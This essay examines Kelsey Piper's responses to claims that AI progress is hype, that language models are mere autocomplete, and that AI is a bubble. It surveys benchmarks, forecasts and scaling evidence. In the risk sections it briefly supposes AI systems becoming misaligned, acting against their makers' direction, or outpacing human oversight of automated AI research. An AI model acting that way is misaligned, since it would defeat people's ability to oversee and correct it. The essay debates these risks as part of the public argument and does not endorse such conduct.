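# Kelsey Piper's replies to people who call AI progress hype

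## What Piper argues, and the questions she keeps apart

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence, and since 2024 a good part of her work has answered people who think AI progress is hype. According to the EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* page, she studied symbolic systems at Stanford, led the writing team at the recruiting platform Triplebyte, and joined Vox in September 2018. There she wrote for Future Perfect, a new section that covered major issues from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the talk *Future Perfect*, Piper said she heard the first rumors of the section at one of the movement's conferences. In August 2025 she joined The Argument, a liberal magazine that Jerusalem Demsas had just founded (Tani, 2025, *The left gets a new publication*). The magazine's *The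 Team* page lists her beat as AI, tech, science and politics.

Both employers have ties that bear on the subject. Vox Media signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Piper's *Where AI predictions go wrong* (June 2024) discloses. The Argument's investors, according to Tani's report, include Open Philanthropy, which also funds research on AI safety. Readers could cite the first tie to suspect her of leaning toward the industry, or the second to suspect her of leaning toward the people who fear it, but her arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

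### The technology and three claims about it

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train these programs on very large amounts of text, and the programs produce text in response to text. Training begins with next-token prediction, in which the program learns to estimate which word or word fragment is likely to come next. The result is a base model, which can only continue the text it receives. All later training is called post-training, in which the company trains the model to follow instructions and uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards some answers over others.

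Scaling means improving models with more computing power, more data and larger networks. GPT-2 was not very good, GPT-3 was much better and GPT-4 was better again, and people who believe in scaling expected the improvement to continue. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, so two people who forecast AGI for the same year may be forecasting different things.

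Piper has answered three claims at length. The first is that progress has stalled or soon will. In June 2024 she named Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, as the best-known people who expected diminishing returns from scale. Other skeptics repeated the claim that November, when the news site The Information reported a sharp slowdown. The second claim is that LLMs are only autocomplete, which Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025. Piper replied in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). The third is that AI is a bubble, meaning investment at prices that later revenue will not justify. The technology columnist Ed Zitron has argued this since March 2024, and Piper replied to him in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026).

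People often make the three claims together, but one is about how fast models improve, one is about what they are, and one is about whether their makers can earn back what they spend. Much of Piper's work separates such questions. Four recur: whether AI is likeable, whether it is capable, whether it is a sound investment, and whether it is dangerous.

### How she separates them

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024, Piper wrote that people tend to conflate "AI sucks" with "AI isn't that useful." She granted most of the complaints about AI. Low-quality generated pictures fill image searches, teachers can hardly set take-home essays any more, and unreliable detection tools have led to false accusations against students. Artists and writers are furious that companies trained models on their work. She thought none of this counted against AI's usefulness, and some of it,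 such as the problem with essays, happens because AI works. She also repeated her view that AI poses "extreme risks." Her own position therefore requires keeping the two claims apart, since she thinks AI is both useful and possibly disastrous.

A year later, in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) applied the point to forecasting. She reviewed other people's predictions for 2025 and thought that those based on mood had done badly. Hating AI, she wrote, "makes you really bad at predicting it," because it leads people to assume that AI must be incompetent or useless. She had the same complaint about people who expect a smooth rise in wealth because they like technology. She contrasted both groups with a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that showed three possible futures for American output: real GDP per head rising to roughly ten times today's level by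 2034, falling to zero because humanity is extinct, or following the existing trend. She called the chart almost comically unhelpful, but more honest than many other analyses of AI.

Piper's remark about hatred offers an explanation of why people get AI wrong, but a writer who detests AI may still have a good argument about it. Marcus and LeCun pointed to specific faults, such as weak logical reasoning and invented facts, and tests can settle whether those faults persist. Piper's remark doesn't help answer that question, and against those two she relied mostly on the skeptics' record of failed predictions.

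Piper compares the finances of AI to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The internet became as big as its promoters imagined, or bigger, but Pets.com still failed. Piper pays $100 a month for Claude and says she gets more than that back in value. She also writes that the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude's maker, could easily bankrupt the loser. An AI company's product can therefore be worth its price to customers even if the company is a bad investment.

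Danger is the hardest question to separate from capability, and Piper's clearest attempt to do so is her June 2024 article. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had just argued that AGI might be a few years away, using a graph that matched successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and so on. Piper objected that he had invented that axis. Nobody knew how far along it an automated AI researcher would sit, so the graph could not show when one would arrive. She thought the skeptics were just as overconfident. But she worried about a scenario in which a company uses AI to automate its own AI research, and a small number of people end up directing vast numbers of AI workers too fast for anyone to oversee. She wrote that one need not think AGI likely by 2027 to take the possibility and its policy implications seriously. Her 2026 reply to Harper applies the same reasoning,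 starting from capability. Accepting that LLMs do more than predict words does not commit a reader to believing that they will wipe out office jobs or become misaligned, that is, pursue goals that conflict with human interests. She sees reasons for and against both predictions.

### Four positions on four questions

In December 2024 the technology writer Casey Newton sorted the field into fewer categories, with one camp that thinks AI is real and dangerous and another that thinks it is fake and bad. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton had misdescribed both who the skeptics are and what they think. Marcus, for example, doesn't fit Newton's scheme. He doubts that LLMs lead to AGI, but Piper quotes him, with approval, as saying of Aschenbrenner's concerns that "we should be worried, no matter how much time we have."

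The positions of four writers who disagree with Piper show that the four questions do better. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) describes LLMs as poorly programmed cloud software and dismisses extinction warnings because AI "can't really do" what they describe. He wants people to look at present harms: chatbots implicated in suicides and shootings, and gas turbines that power data centers and pollute Black communities.

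In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet. They expect the change to take decades and people to stay in control, and they reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Some readers thought this meant that the models are weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had come to agree with them because they were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood the thesis. Kapoor was still defending it in June 2026 on the podcast Hard Fork (2026), against Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects an unprecedented acceleration soon.

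*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) is a third case. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, grants that AI is sophisticated and potentially disruptive in cybersecurity, but he does not think it will exterminate anyone of its own accord. He sees the companies as the danger, because they build systems for surveillance and for replacing workers.

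| | Likeable? | Capable? | Sound investment? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | Much of the dislike is fair | Yes, over a wide range of tasks | Open; the leading firms could fail | Yes, possibly in the extreme |
| Zitron | No | Far less than its makers say | No, a bubble | Yes, through present harms; extinction no |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Neither utopia nor dystopia | Yes, with slow effects | Not part of the thesis | Yes, but people can keep control |
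| Merchant | No, in its present corporate form | Sophisticated | Not his question; he stresses the firms' wealth and power | Yes, because of who runs it; extinction no |

Zitron and Merchant give nearly the same answer on danger, but for different reasons. Zitron's answer depends on the models being weak, so evidence of stronger models counts against it. Merchant's depends on the claim that AI does harm because people have "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to. Stronger models don't weaken that claim, but evidence that a model had acted against its makers' direction would.

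### Whether weak AI is safe AI

Zitron's reasoning shows that the questions are not fully independent, since an AI system that cannot plan, hack or copy itself will not take over anything. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, went further and suggested that beliefs about capability explain most of the quarrel. He argued that most people outside the worried camp doubt that superintelligence is coming and are not really optimists about AI, so they apply to it the opinions they already hold about crypto or social media. If he is right, much risk skepticism is capability skepticism, and few people separate the questions as Piper does.

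The dependence can be written down. For catastrophes that require a very capable system,

P(catastrophe) = P(such a system is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built).

Doubt about capability lowers the first factor. Suppose someone puts both factors at one in ten for the coming decade. The product is one in a hundred, a risk most people would call intolerable in an airliner or a power station. To make the risk negligible through the first factor alone, one has to be almost certain that no such system will arrive. Piper attacked that certainty in June 2024, siding with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe and who called AGI by 2027 plausible because "we are too ignorant to rule it out."

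The formula also leaves out every harm that doesn't require a highly capable system. A chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to encourage a suicidal user, and Zitron's own list consists largely of such cases. Low capability therefore reduces the risks Piper calls extreme but does little about the ones Zitron cares about most.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics hold that talk of danger is part of the hype. O'Connell (2026) wrote in the Irish Times article *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype cycle and serve the industry's need for capital. Merchant, who uses the phrase "doom marketing", says that a company warning that its product might end the world is also telling investors, customers and governments how powerful the product must be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did describe AGI as a threat to humanity's existence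 while he was building it.

The events that prompted both essays don't fit the charge well. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in posts that The Washington Times (2026) quoted. He said senior people tone down their fears for the press and voice them in private, which is the opposite of what an advertising campaign would require. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within the next decade. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found that reply more shocking than the resignation. Zitron, unmoved, denied that Coxon was really quitting the industry and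 referred to a non-profit or PR firm behind a television interview.

Sincere warnings can still be good advertising, so their effects matter too. The critics concede that the warnings can backfire. Zitron wrote that the story had got out of hand and left many people "really scared of AI." Merchant thinks the fear may strengthen the movement against the companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine critical of Silicon Valley, Futrelle (2026) concluded that governments should regulate aggressively. The warnings may have attracted capital in 2023 and may attract regulators now, but their usefulness to a company doesn't show whether they are true.

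In her reply to Harper, Piper wrote that almost nobody who thinks AI is the biggest deal of the age believes it "because Sam Altman said so." In her experience, belief depends mostly on whether a person's daily work has required or allowed them to use AI. She says socialists mostly think AI is hype, except the ones with data-analysis jobs. She bases this on people she meets, not a survey, and one commenter under the article answered that his inbox had been full of AI boosters for three years. Her explanation also covers only some of the questions she separates. Someone who watches Claude repair a program learns that AI is capable but learns very little about extinction risk, and on that subject people outside the companies do rely heavily on what insiders tell them.

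### Where Piper is the skeptic

On May 13, 2026, Piper and Demsas debated in San Francisco whether AI is changing science. Demsas had announced the event with the words "I'm bullish; she's skeptical." The question on the venue's sign was whether AI can cure cancer, and Piper took the doubting side. According to Demsas (2026) in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Piper's main argument is that LLMs are good at verifiable tasks, while curing cancer involves many unverifiable ones. A model can test a program within seconds and try again until it succeeds. Finding out whether a compound helps patients may take years of trials, which fluent reasoning alone does not shorten. Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* calls her "an optimist but not a maximalist" and reports that she expects cures to continue at roughly the rate of the last 40 years.

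Demsas was cautiously optimistic because of early detection. Five-year survival is close to 100% for localized breast cancer and around a third once it has spread, so a tool good at spotting patterns in scans could save many lives without any new drug. She also noticed that people mean different things by "cure cancer". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic counts on models that build better models until one of them can solve everything.

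The two journalists also disagreed about danger. Piper expected less from AI in medicine than Demsas did, but feared it more overall. Demsas described herself as "less convinced than Kelsey" by the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Piper joked that Amodei's route, asking Claude to build God in order to cure cancer, might produce an AI so powerful that Claude itself would advise against it.

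## Claims in 2024 that AI progress had hit a wall

Between June 2024 and January 2025, Piper published three Vox articles on whether AI progress was running out. In the first, she told both sides they were too sure. By the third, she thought the people who said progress had stopped were wrong. Her subject also shifted from what future models would be able to do to how much effect existing models would have, so part of her growing confidence concerns a different claim that is easier to defend.

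### June 2024: both sides too sure

Marcus had already made the skeptics' case in March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, was "hitting a wall." He argued that more data and computing power, without a change in the basic design, would not cure hallucinations (invented facts) or teach a model to abstract. In April 2024, he said in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the slowdown had arrived. He was answering the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had written that capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick relied on measured how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, not capabilities.

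Marcus recalled in an essay for Fortune (2025) that LeCun mocked the idea of a wall when Marcus first wrote about it. By 2024, LeCun had come to share Marcus's doubts about scaling.

Piper answered them in *Where AI predictions go wrong* mostly by appealing to her experience. In six years of reporting on AI, she had kept hearing that some simple task required "true intelligence" and that LLMs would never be able to do it, and within months or years somebody would get an LLM to do it. Experts used to tell her that deep learning could never be used for programming, which had since become one of the models' strongest skills. She bookmarked such claims, and "reasonably often" GPT-4 or a rival could already do the task. But she doesn't say how many of the bookmarked claims held up, so readers can't tell how bad the skeptics' record was.

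Marcus answered this kind of argument when he spoke to Casey Newton for Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that December. Newton had noticed that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts Marcus once used to show the failings of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus suspected that the companies had trained newer models on his published examples, and said that the models often "miss slight variations" of them. He was also unimpressed that scaling had worked so far: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't." His first point is a good objection to retesting old prompts, but a much weaker one to testing models on problems that none of them has seen, which later became the main evidence.

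Piper was just as critical of the optimists. Aschenbrenner had predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do any job a person does remotely, and supported the forecast with the graph whose human-equivalence axis she called invented. She noted that GPT-3 was much better than an elementary schooler at most academic tasks and much worse at picking up a new skill from a few examples, so it doesn't match any single human age. She also asked why he had placed the automated AI researcher six orders of magnitude above GPT-4 and not five, seven or ten. The requirement at seven orders of magnitude is a hundred times the requirement at five.

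Piper concluded that "both sides are wildly overconfident" and listed several possible futures without choosing one. Larger models might keep getting better at reasoning. If they didn't, AI might still become much more effective because people learned to tune the models, cross-check their answers and manage their hallucinations. LLMs might also become one component of a general system, or GPT-5 might be a huge disappointment.

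### December 2024: existing systems are enough

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI and its competitors were changing strategy because of a slowdown in AI progress. A second news report, which Econlib quotes, said that OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's targets and did badly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. It also said that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns on very expensive models.

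Marcus claimed vindication in *CONFIRMED*. He quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that the industry kept adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvement. Marcus predicted that the "financial bubble may burst quickly."

Piper spent several weeks asking researchers in universities and companies whether the reports were right, but most of her reply in *Is AI progress slowing down?* does not depend on the answer. She argued that the effects of AI would grow for years even if nobody ever trained a larger model, because existing systems could already do a great deal of commercially valuable work and hardly anyone had worked out the applications, let alone put them into practice. She allowed that this might take decades, as it had with the internet. But she also wrote that an AI-driven transformation of the world was "definitely going to happen," which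 is a more confident claim than any in the June article.

She dismissed the skeptics' "I told you so" by remarking that many of them had "predicted 20 of the last two AI slowdowns." This is a fair point, because someone who announces a slowdown every few months will be right whenever one arrives, so the announcement is almost no evidence. But her joke also implies that slowdowns happen, and the November reports came from inside the companies, where people had reason to deny the problem. Piper seems to have recognized this. OpenAI released better models two weeks after the report, but she added that nobody could say how much of the gain came from scale, so the reporting might still be correct.

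A few days later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor published an essay with the same title. They agreed with much of what Piper said. They thought it was too early to conclude that scaling had stopped working, since the companies might have run into technical problems or might just need new sources of data. They also thought that people greatly underused existing models, and that products might need a decade or more to catch up with them.

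Piper treats unused capability as impact that is "just waiting to happen." Narayanan and colleagues, however, call the link between capability and real-world effects "extremely weak," partly because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to work unsupervised. They give the example of a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. Making a model reliable takes more engineering, often separately for each application. On this view, much of the invention remains to be done, and that work might fail in some fields.

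They were also cautious about the industry's new strategy, inference scaling, in which a model spends more computation on each question, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. They expected it to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, and much less in writing or translation. One version of the method generates solutions until a verifier, such as a set of software tests, accepts one. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct program along with 5% of the wrong ones. The chance that the first accepted program is correct is

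0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

More attempts cannot raise that figure. Narayanan and colleagues found that performance in realistic coding tests with slightly imperfect verifiers peaked after about ten attempts and then fell. In formal mathematics the ceiling is close to 100%, because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof.

### January 2025: o3 and progress that readers can't see

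On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The announcement prompted Piper's third article, *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (January 2025), in which she used three benchmarks to argue that progress had not hit a wall.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86% on it in 2023, which left later models little room to show improvement. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that a search engine doesn't help with. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than guessing on the hardest set, according to *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025). OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts in September 2024, and o3 improved on its scores by another 10%. ARC-AGI consists of colored-grid puzzles that most people find easy and that earlier models mostly failed. A version of o3 tuned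 for the task scored 88%, at a cost of more than $1,000 for a hard question.

Piper argued that readers stop noticing such progress once it passes what they can judge for themselves. Anyone could see that GPT-3 wrote better than GPT-2. Few people can tell a good answer to a graduate chemistry question from a slightly wrong one, so a model that goes from slightly wrong answers to good ones looks unchanged to them. Garrison Lovely had made the same case in Time a few days earlier, citing a programming test based on real repairs to public software, on which the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely had changed his mind about AI progress; in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* he recalled predicting in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint.

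Ordinary users would notice no improvement whether progress was invisible to them or had really stalled, so the argument depends entirely on the benchmarks. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus called o3's best results "truly impressive" but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show and had not let the public try the model. The demonstration covered mathematics, coding and puzzles, where a company can generate practice problems in bulk, and he had seen no evidence that o3 would be reliable on open-ended work. He cited an estimate that the most accurate version cost about a thousand times as much as paying people online to solve the same puzzles. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called o3 a breakthrough but not AGI, and expected it to score under 30% on the next version of his test.

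Chollet's estimate turned out to be generous. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the original puzzles at medium effort and under 3% on the new ones. The 88% that Piper reported was real, but it came from a configuration that ordinary customers never got.

Piper based her forecast on more than benchmarks, naming three things that would drive AI's effects: falling cost, better interfaces, and greater ability. The first two are close to what Narayanan and colleagues call product development. Her point about cost also partly answers Marcus, because a price of $1,000 per question is an objection only until the price falls. The benchmarks bear on the third driver. They are good evidence that models were learning to solve hard problems with checkable answers, which is enough to refute the claim that progress had stopped, but they are weak evidence of how soon a hospital or an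 insurance office would work differently.

### What happened to the forecasts

Mathematics gave the clearest test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of 300 original, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder fourth tier of 50 research-level problems, each of which took a specialist weeks to develop, and said some might stay unsolved for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author said Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas previous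 systems had looked for numerical shortcuts.

Epoch had since corrected 12 problems and removed 7 after an audit, so the first and last scores are not for exactly the same test, though the changes explain very little of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Models still have room to improve on a new benchmark, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must produce a formal proof or disproof within a fixed budget, and Astra solved two of the problems.

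Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

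The company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18. This record counts against the advice of Narayanan and colleagues, who had told journalists to stop deferring to insiders because insiders guess like everyone else and have something to sell. Both reasons may be true, but the insiders' guesses were still better over this period. Some of the boldest guesses missed badly, though. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, was right to bet against it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% of the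 forecast pace, later revised to about 75%.

Marcus's complaint about test conditions has held up better than his forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Either score would have astonished people in 2024, but only the higher one suggests that the benchmark is close to saturation.

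There is less evidence of real-world change. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, but he also reports that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. This is consistent with Piper's December article, which allowed for change to take decades. But two years of rapid progress in mathematics add little support to a prediction with such a long time frame, and so far Narayanan and colleagues look right that AI capability can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly.

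### Was scaling the cause?

The skeptics' narrower claim, that scaling itself was ceasing to work, held up better than their forecasts. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Pretraining loss figures made public in late 2026 allow a comparison of that model with o3. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a general capability index.

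| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, and it beat GPT-4o by ten points on the index. o3 started from almost the same loss as GPT-4o and beat it by 22 points. The larger base model helped, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped more. The November 2024 reports were therefore right that Orion was a letdown, but the people who concluded that AI had stalled were looking at only one way to improve it. Of the futures Piper listed in June 2024, the closest was the one in which people get much more out of the models by tuning and using them better.

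Marcus deserves some credit, because he had told Newton that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute." Kaplan now writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This supports Piper's view that progress did not depend on scaling alone.

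It does not make computing power unimportant, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that scaling was continuing and that one now had to count the computation a model uses after training as well. Researchers also need chips to find better algorithms in the first place, because most ideas have to be tested by training something. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

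software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labor stays fixed, doubling the computing power available for experiments makes progress about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast. On those numbers, a company that stopped buying chips would also discover new methods more slowly.

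## The claim that language models are only autocomplete

Piper answers people who call LLMs autocomplete by pointing to the training that comes after the base model, which accounts for most of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. Her article appeared in The Argument in early 2026, no later than February 26, and began an occasional column called "Worst Take of the Week." It responded to Tyler Austin Harper's "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works", which The Atlantic published in June 2025.

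Harper argued that LLMs "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror." He said they write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another." He worried about people who take chatbots for friends, therapists or spiritual guides, and he blamed their mistake on ignorance of how the programs work. The venture capitalist Brad Feld (2025) recommended Harper's article in *Is this what happens when people dont understand how AI works* and described "many bizarre conversations" with people who misunderstood what AI is, including several political leaders.

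Piper wrote that she might have ignored the article if Harper had not kept promoting it as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. It is much weaker as an argument about jobs, because whether a chatbot feels anything matters a good deal to someone who wants it as a therapist but little to an employer deciding whether it can do the accounts.

She calls the autocomplete claim "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath coined for misleading claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers. The text often includes the accurate statement, but most readers come away believing something else. Suppose economists estimate that output in 2100 will be 10% lower than it would have been without warming. A newspaper that reports "a 10% loss" has the right number, but many readers will conclude that people in 2100 will be poorer than people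 today. An economy that grows 1.5% a year for 75 years roughly triples, so even after the loss it would be more than two and a half times its present size.

The label fits only claims that are true on some reading. Piper also makes a different charge that is harder to prove, saying that Harper's sentence about lexical items is "in fact, false" of systems like ChatGPT. Her readers mostly attacked her on this second charge.

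### Where the parrot comes from

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means random according to some set of probabilities). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning." According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they also argued that such models were worsening climate change and inequality.

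Bender had made the fuller argument about meaning a year earlier, in a paper with Alexander Koller that she still presents in her talks (Bender 2026). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well enough. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and doesn't know what to advise. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

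Companies no longer train their language models only to continue text. Piper says the parrot label was coined for base models, when further training was still at an early stage.

### From text to answers

Companies train a base model by adjusting the network to lower its average error at predicting each token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all the tokens before it),

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 90%, the error at that point is small. If it gave 1%, the error is large. Guessing well takes knowledge. James Gleick, in his review *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, traces today's chatbots to an experiment in 1950 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon thought that people carry a store of unconscious knowledge about their language, and he measured it by having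 someone guess a text letter by letter.

Piper wanted to show readers a base model, so she installed GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880." It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by a claim that this person was elected to Congress in 1887. The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, and no president resigned until 1974. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued the instruction like any other text, producing a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor who had buried an old question among some old documents.

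Instruction training comes next. The company shows the base model many examples of requests followed by good responses and adjusts it until it answers new requests in the same way. A model with this training at least attempts the verse. Claude's poem began "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes," and when Piper asked for criticism, Claude wrote that "Rutherford" spoils the meter.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the company scores them. A common form of the method adjusts the model to maximize

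average score − β × (distance from the earlier model),

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. Piper describes this stage as teaching models to prefer accurate and satisfying answers and to refuse some requests. She suggests that people should describe a finished LLM as a machine that finds the response its creators would most approve of. That was a good description of ChatGPT in 2022. It leaves out much of what produced o3 and its successors, because in mathematics and programming the score can come from a program that checks the answer, whether or not anyone approves of it.

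### What GPT-2 can and cannot show

Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak text predictor. Unlike Claude, it is a tiny model from 2019 and has had no post-training, so readers cannot tell from her demonstration which difference caused the bad answers.

In an older experiment, OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and it answered 4.1% correctly. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) reported 29.9% for GPT-3, also a base model but with more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For both models, the researchers put a few questions and answers in the prompt, so that the natural way to continue the text was with another answer. These results show that a large base model has learned many facts, and that Piper's bare question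 was a poor way to elicit them.

Increasing a model's size helped much less with following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues used instruction training and reinforcement learning on a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its responses to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This supports Piper's main point better than her own demonstration does, because the model without post-training was a worse assistant despite being much larger.

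### One token at a time

One reader called Piper's article "a weird flavor of aggressive ignorance" and said that Harper was correct. The reader wrote that all LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and that almost all of the information is in the base model.

The reader is right about the output. A finished model still assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If Harper's sentence describes that loop, it's close to true and Piper shouldn't have called it false. She has a better case against the word "guesses". A base model's probabilities are guesses about what comes next in a text that somebody wrote. After reinforcement learning there is no such text, and the probabilities are how often the model will choose each token, much as a chess program's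 probabilities indicate which move it will play.

Harper's conclusion doesn't follow from the loop in either case. A person dictating a proof also produces one word at a time. We can infer almost nothing from the loop about what goes into choosing each word or how good the choice can be.

Piper tried to make this point with another example. An LLM will write surprising, unpredictable text if someone asks for it, and she wondered how a program that could only produce the most likely token could also produce the least likely one. When the prompt says "write something surprising", though, surprising text is the likely continuation. Her example refutes people who think LLMs can only produce the most typical sentence, but a defender of next-token prediction can accept it.

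In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that the readers' objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training shaped the network to predict, but it may do so by any method that works. Alexander also says that people are next-token predictors in roughly the sense that LLMs are, based on predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations. That theory is more contested than evolution, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument shows only that the training goal doesn't determine the method, so researchers have to examine the network to find out what the method is.

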